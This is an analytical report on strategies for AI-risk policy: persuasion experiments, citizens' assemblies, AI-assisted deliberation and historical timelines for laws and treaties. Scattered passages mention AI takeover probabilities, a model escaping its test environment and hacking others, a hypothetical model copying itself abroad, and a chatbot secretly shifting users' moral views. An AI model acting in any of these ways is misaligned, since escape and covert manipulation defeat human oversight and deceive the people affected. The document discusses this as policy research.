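- Of 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance, 15 contain the word "superintelligence" and one contains "takeover".

A commenter had an AI model read the submissions instead of searching for keywords, and found that 108 of them (7%) mentioned loss of control or something similar. Charbel replied that only about ten described it as a threat to humanity's existence. Both counts can be right, but the keyword count understated submitters' awareness of the danger.

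Charbel illustrates the value of political will with Greenblatt's estimate that the risk of an AI takeover is about 45% in a world like today's and 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. Greenblatt has since raised the second figure to about 19%. The agreement would still reduce the risk by 26 percentage points, so a campaign that made such an agreement only slightly more likely could be very valuable. Charbel wants at least one advocate for every researcher.

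Several commenters replied that advocates need research to know what to ask for. One doubted that today's best practices are good enough. Another expected AI systems that keep learning after release, which could make many current safety tests obsolete, and worried that campaigning for the wrong tests might do harm. This is the nearsightedness problem Ord describes. Charbel answered that outside testing and incident reports produce evidence that would show whether existing measures are failing. This answer works well for the foundation's reporting rule but less well for a treaty, whose terms are hard to change after ratification.

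Charbel also considers an objection from Richard Ngo, who thinks that raising awareness backfires when advocates have no concrete proposals, because alarmed people then join the race or found new AI companies. Charbel agrees that this can happen but says advocates now have clear requests. Dean Ball fears that governments will lock in bad rules if they act early. Charbel thinks they disagree because Ball considers catastrophe unlikely.

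Charbel concludes that a crisis leads to regulation only if somebody has already explained what it would mean. He concedes that Anthropic's model Mythos may have done more for political awareness of cyber risk than every civil society organisation combined, but in his own meetings with ministers' staff, people's concern stopped at cyberattacks. If he is right, the foundation should have advocates and a draft rule ready before the next crisis, which costs much less than persuading everybody in advance.

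### Telling people that it will happen soon

Forecasts that AI will arrive soon would help campaigners if people responded to them. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment on this by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, with a different arrival date for each group (2026, 2030 or 2060). The control group received no timeline. Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would disappear, rated their worry about job loss, and gave their views on policies such as limits on automation, job retraining and a universal basic income.

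Earlier dates generally did not make people more worried or more supportive of these policies. Pooling the three forecasts, Menon and Zhang found that reading any of them slightly raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change policy preferences. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss by itself, perhaps because it seemed more believable than a claim of imminent disruption.

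Menon and Zhang's experiment can't rule out small effects. If the groups were about equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two groups. The experiment would often have missed much smaller differences.

Many participants may also have already expected advanced AI to arrive soon. *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that, in surveys by the nonprofit Sentience Institute, the median American in 2023 thought AI would have "general intelligence" within two years and reach human level within five. Such a person would have learned very little from a forecast of 2026 or 2030.

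Menon and Zhang tested warnings about job loss, and warnings about extinction could work differently. Someone who expects to lose a job can retrain, so an early date is no reason to want a new law. People can't protect themselves from extinction that way, so its date might matter more to them. But people who find extinction far-fetched may not care when forecasters expect it.

Urgency did work in a climate campaign. For *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion on a randomised trial with over 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff, and measured clicks on links to local climate talks. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* reports that urgent messages, messages about local floods and direct instructions did best, although people had said they would respond to gentle, polite messages. Clicking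 on a link is a much smaller step than supporting a new tax or a ban, but the trial suggests that urgency helps when people can act straight away.

Messages about AI can change policy preferences, despite the null result on timelines. In an online experiment by Brodeur at the University of Ottawa, negative messages about AI's environmental impact raised support for regulation and lowered support for government subsidies. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference. People's policy views may depend more on the kind of harm described than on when it is expected.

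### An evening at Harvard

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 provides direct evidence on appeals about extinction. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same survey before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

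That makes the change look larger than it was. Respondents chose among seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents didn't change their answer at all. Newcomers moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
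| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other respondent had heard nothing about the subject before.)

The pattern gives some support to Charbel's view that many policymakers are unworried mainly because nobody has discussed the danger with them, but the evidence comes from only 15 people, who had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. The study had no control group, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author. Before his talk, 93% of respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. The survey had no question about any particular policy, so it can't show whether people who became more worried also wanted a treaty.

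### Which harms move people to act

Extinction may be a poor opening message for a general audience. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages on six themes. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last overall.

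Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced, but their survey didn't test these explanations. They acknowledge that the 1983 film *The Day After* is an awkward case, because it was about mass death and yet they credit it with changing public opinion on nuclear weapons. They answer that many viewers at the time remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

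A forced ranking shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them changes minds, and the Facebook trial suggests that people misjudge what will move them. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, set out plans for a better test in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. In March 2026 it ran a preregistered, randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, gives the scores for willingness to act: 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job loss, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. These scores appear to be relative to the strongest message, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

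Extinction came last in both the American ranking and the British trial. Jobs came first in the ranking but did much worse in the trial. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. The same attitude could explain why Menon and Zhang's participants became more concerned about unemployment without wanting new policies.

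Campaigners may not have to choose a single harm. A policy advocate who commented on Charbel's essay reported that, in the British trial, reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. People may need to see how a catastrophe could happen before they worry about it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), based on focus groups in July and August, also recommends building up to future catastrophes, starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others. The focus groups were not a randomised comparison, so another order might work as well.

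A campaign that starts with familiar harms may win a law that covers only those harms. A limit on data centres' water use, for example, would do little to stop a company from building superintelligence. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a hopeful precedent, because concern about one child's death helped to produce a broad system of regulation that ministers can extend. However, it describes the overlap between such systems and the rules needed for the most advanced AI as the least proven part of its argument.

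### Making AI research shameful

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued for moral pressure on AI researchers in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (May 2023). If people came to regard AI researchers as they regard white nationalists, he wrote, those sensitive to social pressure would leave the field, and AGI would not arrive for a long time. He thought a backlash strong enough to slow AGI was fairly likely by 2043.

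Stigma appeals to people who want fast action because it requires no legislation or treaty. But 2043 is ten years after the AI safety leaders' median date for AGI, so even if Miller is right about the backlash, it could come too late. On the LEAP experts' forecast, it would probably come in time. Stigma would also drive out the most conscientious researchers first, which might leave the work to people who care less about safety. In *Likelihood of an anti-AI backlash*, Miller concedes that the issue could become partisan, with left-wing populists objecting to unemployment and religious conservatives objecting to "simulated souls".

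No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to moral or religious messages about AI risk. The nearest evidence comes from Social Change Lab's trial, in which anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People are usually angry when they think somebody has done wrong, so this is weak evidence that moral appeals could prompt action. But it is a correlation, and people who were already inclined to act may have been angrier.

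A different backlash, against data centres, is already under way. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that more than 800 community groups in 49 US states oppose data centres, and that opposition blocked or delayed $130 billion of construction in the first quarter of 2026. By contrast, about 300 people attended the largest protest held by PauseAI, an international group that campaigns on extinction risk. The data-centre protesters mostly object to electricity bills, water use and noise. They may slow AI anyway by making computing power scarcer, but they could be satisfied if companies paid for the electricity and built elsewhere.

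### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics think campaigns about extinction have a downside even if they work. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp make the objection more fully on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates the effects of automated systems. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to multiplying a small chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, because no present harm can outweigh the result.

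Müller and Spielkamp argue that money and influence follow the same logic. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had directed $336 million to AI safety research, and its fellowship programme placed a fellow in the office of a senator who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI. They add that worrying about extinction is convenient for AI companies because it doesn't threaten their current profits.

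*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the objection into premises and questions whether talk of existential risk causes the effects that critics blame on it. For instance, ChatGPT may have caused the surges in both AI investment and worry. The paper accepts, however, that very abstract warnings could distract people if they explicitly played down current harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments conducted between February and June 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read headlines about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, or to read none. Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point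 scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which stayed higher than concern about existential risk throughout.

One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with 4,800 new participants and found no such effect.

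This is good evidence about what individuals worry about, but Müller and Spielkamp are mainly concerned with institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. Although a person can worry about two things at once, a foundation can't spend the same money on both.

The limited evidence on institutions is mixed. The submissions to the United Nations mention "cyber" 35 times as often as "superintelligence", and Charbel reports that child safety was the main AI risk on the agenda at the last G7 summit. Extinction has not come to dominate those forums. Philanthropy looks different, because AI safety funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. To show that this money came at the expense of work on present harms, critics would need to know what the donors would otherwise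 have done with it. Some might have given it to biosecurity or kept it invested.

### Do the effects last, and do they reach the law?

Most of these studies measured opinions shortly after people had heard or read something. Charbel cites a study of *deep canvassing*, in which campaigners hold personal conversations of about ten minutes on people's doorsteps. Deep canvassing is among the most effective persuasion methods known, but it shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of opinion to the 53rd.

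He concludes that advocates must repeat themselves. Repetition works better the more slowly the effect fades. If each conversation adds 0.08 and nothing fades, ten conversations add 0.8, a very large change. If half the accumulated effect fades before each new conversation, the total never exceeds 0.16, however many conversations there are. A short deadline gives the effect less time to fade, but it also gives advocates less time to repeat themselves.

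Moral views can apparently shift for longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot that posed as a neutral ethics coach. People rated an immoral act from 1 to 9, and the chatbot then secretly tried to move their rating towards the other end of the scale within five minutes. Judging a single act is very different from supporting a policy. The deception also rules the method out for most campaigners, because an organisation that warns about dangerous AI while secretly using AI to manipulate people would deserve to lose the public's trust.

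Votes seem harder to change than attitudes. According to research Charbel cites, brief contact from a campaign has almost no effect on how people vote. Public agreement doesn't reliably produce laws either. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 63% of Americans supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans, and no ban followed. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a study of nearly 1,800 US policy questions, which found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did. The essay argues that this changes once an issue starts to decide elections. AI probably doesn't decide elections yet, since only about 1% of Americans name it as the country's most important problem in Gallup's polling. A campaign that persuades more people to support regulation may therefore achieve less than one that makes existing supporters care more.

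Approaching legislators directly looks more promising. A three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. In Canada, one of its staff brought together members of parliament from several parties, which led to hearings on superintelligence. An argument that does badly with the public may still persuade people whose job is to consider unlikely disasters. Forty members of the US Congress have spoken publicly about AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Charbel gives a doubling time of 5.5 months, though growth from about four members to forty since early 2023 implies roughly a year. He counts only about three who push for safety even when it hurts them politically.

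Statements and hearings fall short of a law, and nobody knows how many of these politicians would have spoken up anyway as AI improved. A funder could find out fairly cheaply. If the foundation paid for briefings on its reporting rule, it could randomly choose which legislators' offices the advocates visit first, then compare how many legislators in each group support the bill before the advocates visit the second group.

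## Citizens' assemblies: what can public deliberation do, and how fast?

The organisers of a citizens' assembly draw names by lot to form a group that roughly resembles the population. The members hear from experts, question them, discuss what they have learned in small groups and vote on recommendations. The organisers leave the conclusion to the members, whereas persuasion campaigners start with one and try to win people over to it. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,000 such assemblies and similar processes worldwide.

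Supporters value assemblies partly for their legitimacy. Deliberative democrats hold that a collective decision is legitimate if it comes from good reasoning among equals, and that adding up people's existing preferences isn't enough. According to Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, this requires that participants have the relevant facts, a roughly equal chance to speak and a concern for the common good, and that people can trace how the discussion affected the outcome.

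An assembly can also show what people value once they have thought a question through. If a pollster asks whether much better medicine would justify a 1% risk of catastrophe, most people will answer within seconds, many without having thought about it before. Assembly members have days to hear the arguments and change their minds. Research that Chwalisz and colleagues cite suggests that assemblies can produce well-reasoned recommendations, reduce polarisation and build trust, though Chwalisz runs an institute that promotes assemblies. Good reasoning also doesn't guarantee a good decision when experts disagree about the facts, as they do about AI risk.

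### The Swiss assembly on AI

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends in November 2025 discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 of those volunteered for all four days. A weighted lottery then picked 40 volunteers who matched the population as closely as possible in age, sex, education and political position. The weighting corrected some of the bias among volunteers, lowering the share who had been to university from 49% to 37.5%. It couldn't correct for interest in the subject, and the 2.5% of invited people who volunteered were probably unusually interested in AI or politics.

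On the first day, members learned how AI works and met two members of parliament. On the second day they heard more experts and sorted their concerns into eight groups, which they cut to five on the third day. On the last day they drafted and voted on 20 proposals. They asked for a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a task force against cybercrime, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by people.

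None of the proposals deals with extinction or any other AI catastrophe, although about 63% of respondents to the survey were very or extremely worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. According to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, 40% put preventing uncontrolled AI among their top two priorities for Swiss policy. The members came closest to the subject in their preamble, where they called for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves. They also wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and urged the authorities to act without delay.

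The briefings may explain the omission. The opening talk covered AI's history, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects, while the politicians discussed digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. Members who hear little about how AI could cause a catastrophe have little basis for proposing ways to prevent one. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) compared the French and British climate assemblies and concluded that organisers need to help members understand the scale and urgency of a problem. Still, the Swiss members may have known about catastrophic risk and thought other issues mattered more.

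The organiser, EPFL, also had an interest in the subject. The main speaker co-directs the EPFL AI Center, members viewed AI more favourably by the end, and one proposal is for lasting research funding, with EPFL as a possible recipient. This doesn't prove bias, and members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But a foundation that funds an assembly on AI would be wise to let an independent panel choose the speakers, especially if the foundation already has a view on extinction.

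EPFL's *Switzerland and AI* announced the assembly in March 2025, when recruitment was due to "begin shortly". The first session took place eight months later, and the report came out three months after that, in February 2026. The process therefore took at least eleven months, including four days of deliberation by the members.

No public authority had promised to act on the results. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* calls the report a "compass for policymakers" but mentions no official response. Swiss officials held a separate consultation five days before the assembly opened. The Office fédéral de la justice's *Comment mettre en œuvre la convention du Conseil de l’Europe sur l’IA* (2025) summarises this participatory working day on putting the Council of Europe's AI convention into Swiss law. ICTjournal's *Un nouveau groupe parlementaire veut renforcer la place suisse de l’IA*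 (2026) reports that nearly 30 members of parliament formed a group in October 2026 to promote AI innovation and responsible use, but nothing suggests that the assembly prompted it.

### What a government's promise adds

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate had much stronger official backing. President Emmanuel Macron announced it in spring 2019, after protests against a fuel tax. The government asked 150 randomly chosen people how to cut France's emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially just way. They worked from October 2019 to June 2020 (Duvic-Paoli 2022, *Reimagining the Making of Climate Law and Policy in Citizens' Assemblies*).

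Macron promised to submit the members' proposals "without filters" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly as regulations, though he could reject three. The members made 149 proposals, and according to the IEA's *Citizen’s Climate Convention in France*, he committed to 146. Parliament adopted a climate law in August 2021.

| | Swiss assembly on AI | French climate convention |
|---|---|---|
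| Members | 40 | 150 |
| From announcement to first session | About 8 months | About 6 months |
| From first session to last | 16 days | About 9 months |
| What followed | A report after 3 months | A law after 14 months |

The law fell well short of the promise. Foulon and Delage, in *An Analysis of the Climate Bill*, found that the bill as it stood in May 2021 included 18 proposals intact and 105 in part, and omitted the other 26. For example, the members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train takes less than four hours, but the bill set the limit at two and a half hours, which covered just five routes. Members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had handled their work.

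Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, examined the convention's longer-term effects and judged it more influential than people generally assume. By their count, the government had implemented 20% of the recommendations and another 51% in modified form. Several recommendations were new to the political debate. An assembly can therefore put a neglected subject on the agenda, which may be the most useful thing one could do for catastrophic AI risk.

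The same study found that the government favoured incentives over regulation and responded more to detailed proposals. A limit on the computing power used to train AI is regulation, so a government might well drop it from an assembly's list. Four days are also too few to write such a limit in detail. If the foundation wanted a law from its assembly, it would do better to ask one narrow question, have a minister promise before the first session to respond, and allow months for drafting.

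### Four jobs for an assembly

Xiyue's *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (August 2026) separates four tasks that people often lump together as AI governance. Suppose a company discovers that one of its models has copied itself to servers abroad.

1. *Stating values.* Long before the incident, somebody has to decide how much risk society should accept in return for AI's benefits. Xiyue thinks assemblies are exceptionally well suited to this, because it is a moral question and leaves time to think.
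2. *Diagnosing the incident.* Investigators have to find out how the model got out and what it can do. This needs specialists and has to happen fast, and sharing the technical details with a large group could itself be dangerous.
3. *Choosing the emergency response.* Officials may have to shut down a data centre within hours. An assembly can't meet in time, but it can help to set limits on their powers in advance.
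4. *Reviewing what happened.* Afterwards, an assembly can judge whether officials and companies acted legitimately, by the standards that the first task produced.

The first two tasks are harder to separate than they look. Investigators will seldom be certain that a model is dangerous, and somebody has to decide whether a 10% chance is enough to shut it down. Estimating the probability is a job for specialists, but how high it should be before the government acts depends on values. An assembly could set that threshold in advance, without knowing anything about the particular model.

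Xiyue's evidence is also thin. The essay's only example is the French convention, which illustrates the first task. Xiyue bases the proposal for emergencies on what assemblies are good at and cites no trial of it.

### Consent before the emergency

Public deliberation is slow, so a citizens' assembly could help set limits on emergency powers before they are needed. It might recommend that officials may suspend an AI model for 30 days if two independent teams find it dangerous, that only parliament can extend the suspension, and that officials must publish their reasons within a week. If parliament wrote these limits into law, officials could act on the day of an incident under rules the public had helped shape.

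Alternatively, officials can stretch powers that a legislature granted for another purpose, as the US government did when it used export controls against Anthropic's models. This can also be fast, but nobody has asked the public how far such powers should reach.

The preparation takes as long as it does for any other law. If the foundation started now and matched the French timetable, the limits would come into force in about April 2029. Ord's forecast implies a roughly 90% chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by then, but the AI Futures Project's forecast implies that a superhuman AI researcher would already have existed for more than a year. A parliament that feared the earlier arrival could immediately pass an emergency power with an expiry date and ask an assembly what should replace it.

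Limits written in advance may not fit the emergency that actually happens. If they are too tight, officials will either break them or fail to act, and if they are too loose, a government could use them to silence a company it dislikes. It also matters who decides that an emergency exists. Requiring confirmation from outside the government would help, but would delay action by a few hours or days. Forty people chosen by lot also can't consent on behalf of millions, so a vote in parliament or a referendum would still have to supply the authority. The assembly would show what people want once they have thought about it.

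### Can AI speed up deliberation?

Assemblies are slow and expensive, so many people hope AI can make them quicker and larger. Weinberg describes software that sorts thousands of comments into themes and shows where groups agree. Fort Collins, Colorado, for instance, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land, a task its staff couldn't have done themselves. AI can also translate discussions as they happen and explain technical documents in plain language.

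Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, sets out the boldest plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She would prefer a global citizens' assembly after several years of meetings around the world, but fears there may not be time, so she proposes three tiers. First, companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and shouldn't do, and produce a draft "constitution" within months. Second, people would test and correct the draft in online discussions. Third, local and national assemblies would meet, followed by a global assembly that could ratify or replace the draft. If AI advanced too fast for the later tiers, the world would at least have the draft.

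Several trials show that parts of this process work. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. The model was less biased in some areas than the standard one. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week. In 2022, Meta brought together almost 6,500 people from 32 countries for small online group discussions about bullying in virtual reality.

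The fastest of these trials involved no deliberation in the usual sense. Its 81,000 users each talked to a machine and never heard one another's reasons, so it was closer to a very large survey with open questions. The same is true of a French consultation on AI that ended in October 2025, *Comment l’IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?* (2025). It attracted 33,922 participants and 1,025 proposals, but only about three votes per participant. Meta's forum is better evidence that deliberation can be scaled up, because its participants talked to one another.

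AI also saves the least time in the slowest parts of the process. The Swiss members deliberated for only four days out of eleven months, and the French law took another 14 months after the convention finished. A tool that summarised every discussion instantly would have shortened neither delay by much. Landemore's plan would save more time, because companies that already reach a billion people don't need to recruit anyone by post. But the participants would be whoever uses chatbots, rather than people selected by lot. Landemore accepts that this limits the plan's legitimacy and points out that men alone wrote most early democratic constitutions, which later generations corrected. Those corrections often took more than a century, so the comparison offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks time is short.

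Summaries may also lose unusual views. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan in which 200 people raise the same concern about one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary could fold their concern into a general heading or leave it out. Warnings about extinction could easily be lost in the same way in a consultation on AI. However, AI can recover views that cruder methods miss, such as the mentions of loss of control that a keyword search missed in the submissions to the United Nations. It makes sense to use such tools and have participants check the summary before decision-makers see it, as Weinberg recommends.

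A more serious problem is that, under Landemore's plan, the companies whose products the constitution would govern would also word the questions, run the interviews and summarise the answers. Landemore suggests having models from several companies debate one another, which would leave a record that outsiders could check, but she admits that a few laboratories would still control all the models. She also cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with survey data from 88 countries and found that the values of many models were more extreme than those of the average person in any of those countries.

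A chatbot could also change people's views while collecting them. The fake ethics coach did so by design, and a company with a stake in the answers could do the same to millions of users in private, where nobody would see the pattern. Human facilitators can manipulate people too, but in a room with 40 members, somebody may notice and object.

Chwalisz and colleagues raise a different worry, that too much automation removes the effort that makes deliberation worthwhile. They distinguish AI that supports people's abilities, for example by translating a speaker's words, from AI that replaces them, for example by writing a member's contribution. Translation looks like the most promising use for now. The Swiss organisers hope to extend their assembly to the country's other language regions, and live translation would let members from every region talk to each other.

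Companies, like governments, have tended to ignore the results of public consultation. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of taking public input, but Landemore, who advised the programme, says it led to nothing on the scale of OpenAI's reach. A small internal team at Anthropic wrote the new constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, with input from a few outside experts and the model itself. Faster consultation won't help much until someone with power agrees to follow the results.

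### Safety first, values later?

Landemore wants people to start deciding now what AI is for. Ord and MacAskill have both suggested that humanity should instead make itself safe from existential risk first, and then take a long time, perhaps centuries, to work out what is worth doing with the future. They call this second stage the *long reflection*. Humanity would put off irreversible steps, such as settling other galaxies, until the reflection was finished.

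The case for postponing moral questions is that preventing extinction is urgent and most moral questions can wait. People who disagree about religion, animals or the ideal society can all agree to prevent extinction and continue their debates afterwards. Their descendants will probably also reason better about these questions. MacAskill's example is an educated European of 1600 who took slavery for granted and would have been a poor choice to settle humanity's values permanently. People today may have blind spots just as large. On this view, money spent on an assembly about the meaning of progress would do more good if it helped to pass a safety law.

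The objection is that some moral choices will not stay open. Companies are already deciding which values to train into AI systems and whose orders those systems obey. If a small group used AI to seize permanent power, it could cancel the reflection or allow only the conclusions it liked. Taylor and MacAskill think power could easily go to people whose values aren't good enough, even if AI never takes over.

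Some people who worry about this also argue that a human takeover could come before an AI one, because a head of state who already commands an army needs less AI capability to seize power than an AI system that starts with nothing. Others reply that the gap might be only a few months and that a global halt to AI development would allow time to deal with both. If the gap is that short, the two dangers have nearly the same deadline, which is a reason to work on them together unless the halt is already likely.

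Whether to postpone a question depends on how likely it is to stay open. Suppose people would answer it correctly 60% of the time if they decided now and 90% of the time after a long reflection, but only 20% of the time if events settled it for them. (The figures are invented.) If p is the chance that the question is still open when the reflection begins, postponing is better when

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.6

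which means that p must be above 57%. Whether humanity should spread through the galaxy will very probably still be open in 2100, so it can wait. Whether a company may train its AI to obey its own executives ahead of the law might be settled within a few years, and a citizens' assembly could take up that question next year.

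## Historical and current cases: how long do laws, treaties and moral campaigns take?

An assembly's recommendations aren't binding until a parliament or a group of governments adopts them. The foundation has allowed about four years for its law and eight to twelve for its treaty. These are only guesses so far, but we can check them against past laws and treaties.

The table shows the time from the first serious proposal to when the main duties begin to apply. The last column shows when a measure started in December 2026 would take effect at the same pace.

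| Measure | First serious proposal | Agreement | Main duties apply | Total | Same pace from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents | May 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months | Mid-2027 |
| California's law on frontier AI | February 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 2 years | Late 2028 |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals | 1983 | September 1987 | July 1989 | 6 years | About 2033 |
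| Landmine ban | October 1992 | December 1997 | March 1999 | 6 years | 2033 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 7 years | 2033–34 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 11 years | 2038 |
| British abolition of slavery | 1823 | August 1833 | August 1834, in full August 1838 | 11–15 years | 2038–42 |
| British abolition of the slave trade | May 1787 | March 1807 | May 1807 | 20 years | 2046 |
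| Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy | June 1946 | Never | Never | – | – |

Three of these measures would arrive in about 2033, the AI safety leaders' median date for AGI. A treaty that took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would arrive in 2038, Ord's median for transformative AI. The foundation's guess for its treaty therefore looks reasonable. Four years for a law falls between the Californian and European cases.

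The Californian law is the closest thing to the foundation's reporting rule, since it requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. It took much longer than the few months the foundation had in mind. The governor vetoed a more ambitious bill in September 2024 (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*) and signed the narrower one a year later.

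The starting dates are judgement calls, and they greatly affect how long each case appears to have taken. The Montreal Protocol took about 15 years, counted from 1974, when two chemists first warned that CFCs could destroy ozone. The landmine ban took under two and a half years, counted from when Canada invited governments to sign a treaty. People have been proposing AI treaties for several years, so the foundation's treaty may already be partway through the process.

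### Where the time went

Drafting was seldom the slow part. The Irish foreign minister Frank Aiken proposed limits on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea unanimously three years later. The United States and the Soviet Union then argued for years, largely about whether NATO allies could share control of American weapons. The two powers submitted identical drafts in August 1967, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature less than a year later.

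The Baruch Plan had failed because of the same kind of distrust. In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs after an international authority had taken control of all dangerous nuclear activity, with no veto to protect violators from punishment. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Everyone involved knew about Hiroshima and worked quickly, so more urgency would probably not have helped.

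In the EU, much of the delay came after agreement. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply two years later. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July 2026, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Even without the delay, the Act would be an imperfect model for the foundation because, as Druzin and colleagues point out, it doesn't directly address extinction. The same is true of the Council of Europe's AI convention of May 2024, the first binding international treaty on AI. Its drafters deliberately kept its principles very general.

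The British campaign against the slave trade suggests that persuasion can be much faster than legislation. Abolitionists founded their society in 1787. Five years later, after more than 500 petitions, the House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually by 1796. The House of Lords stalled, and war with France and the slave revolt in Saint-Domingue made reform look dangerous. In 1806 abolitionists presented a bill mainly as a war measure and won a law that stopped British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. It ended much of the trade a year before Parliament banned the rest.

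The campaign won over one chamber in five years but needed another fifteen to get a full ban on the slave trade. Ending slavery itself took a second campaign. Even then, Parliament paid the owners £20 million and made most of the freed people work as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838, 51 years after the first society met. The foundation's campaign of moral persuasion might likewise change many minds by the early 2030s and still be too late to change the law.

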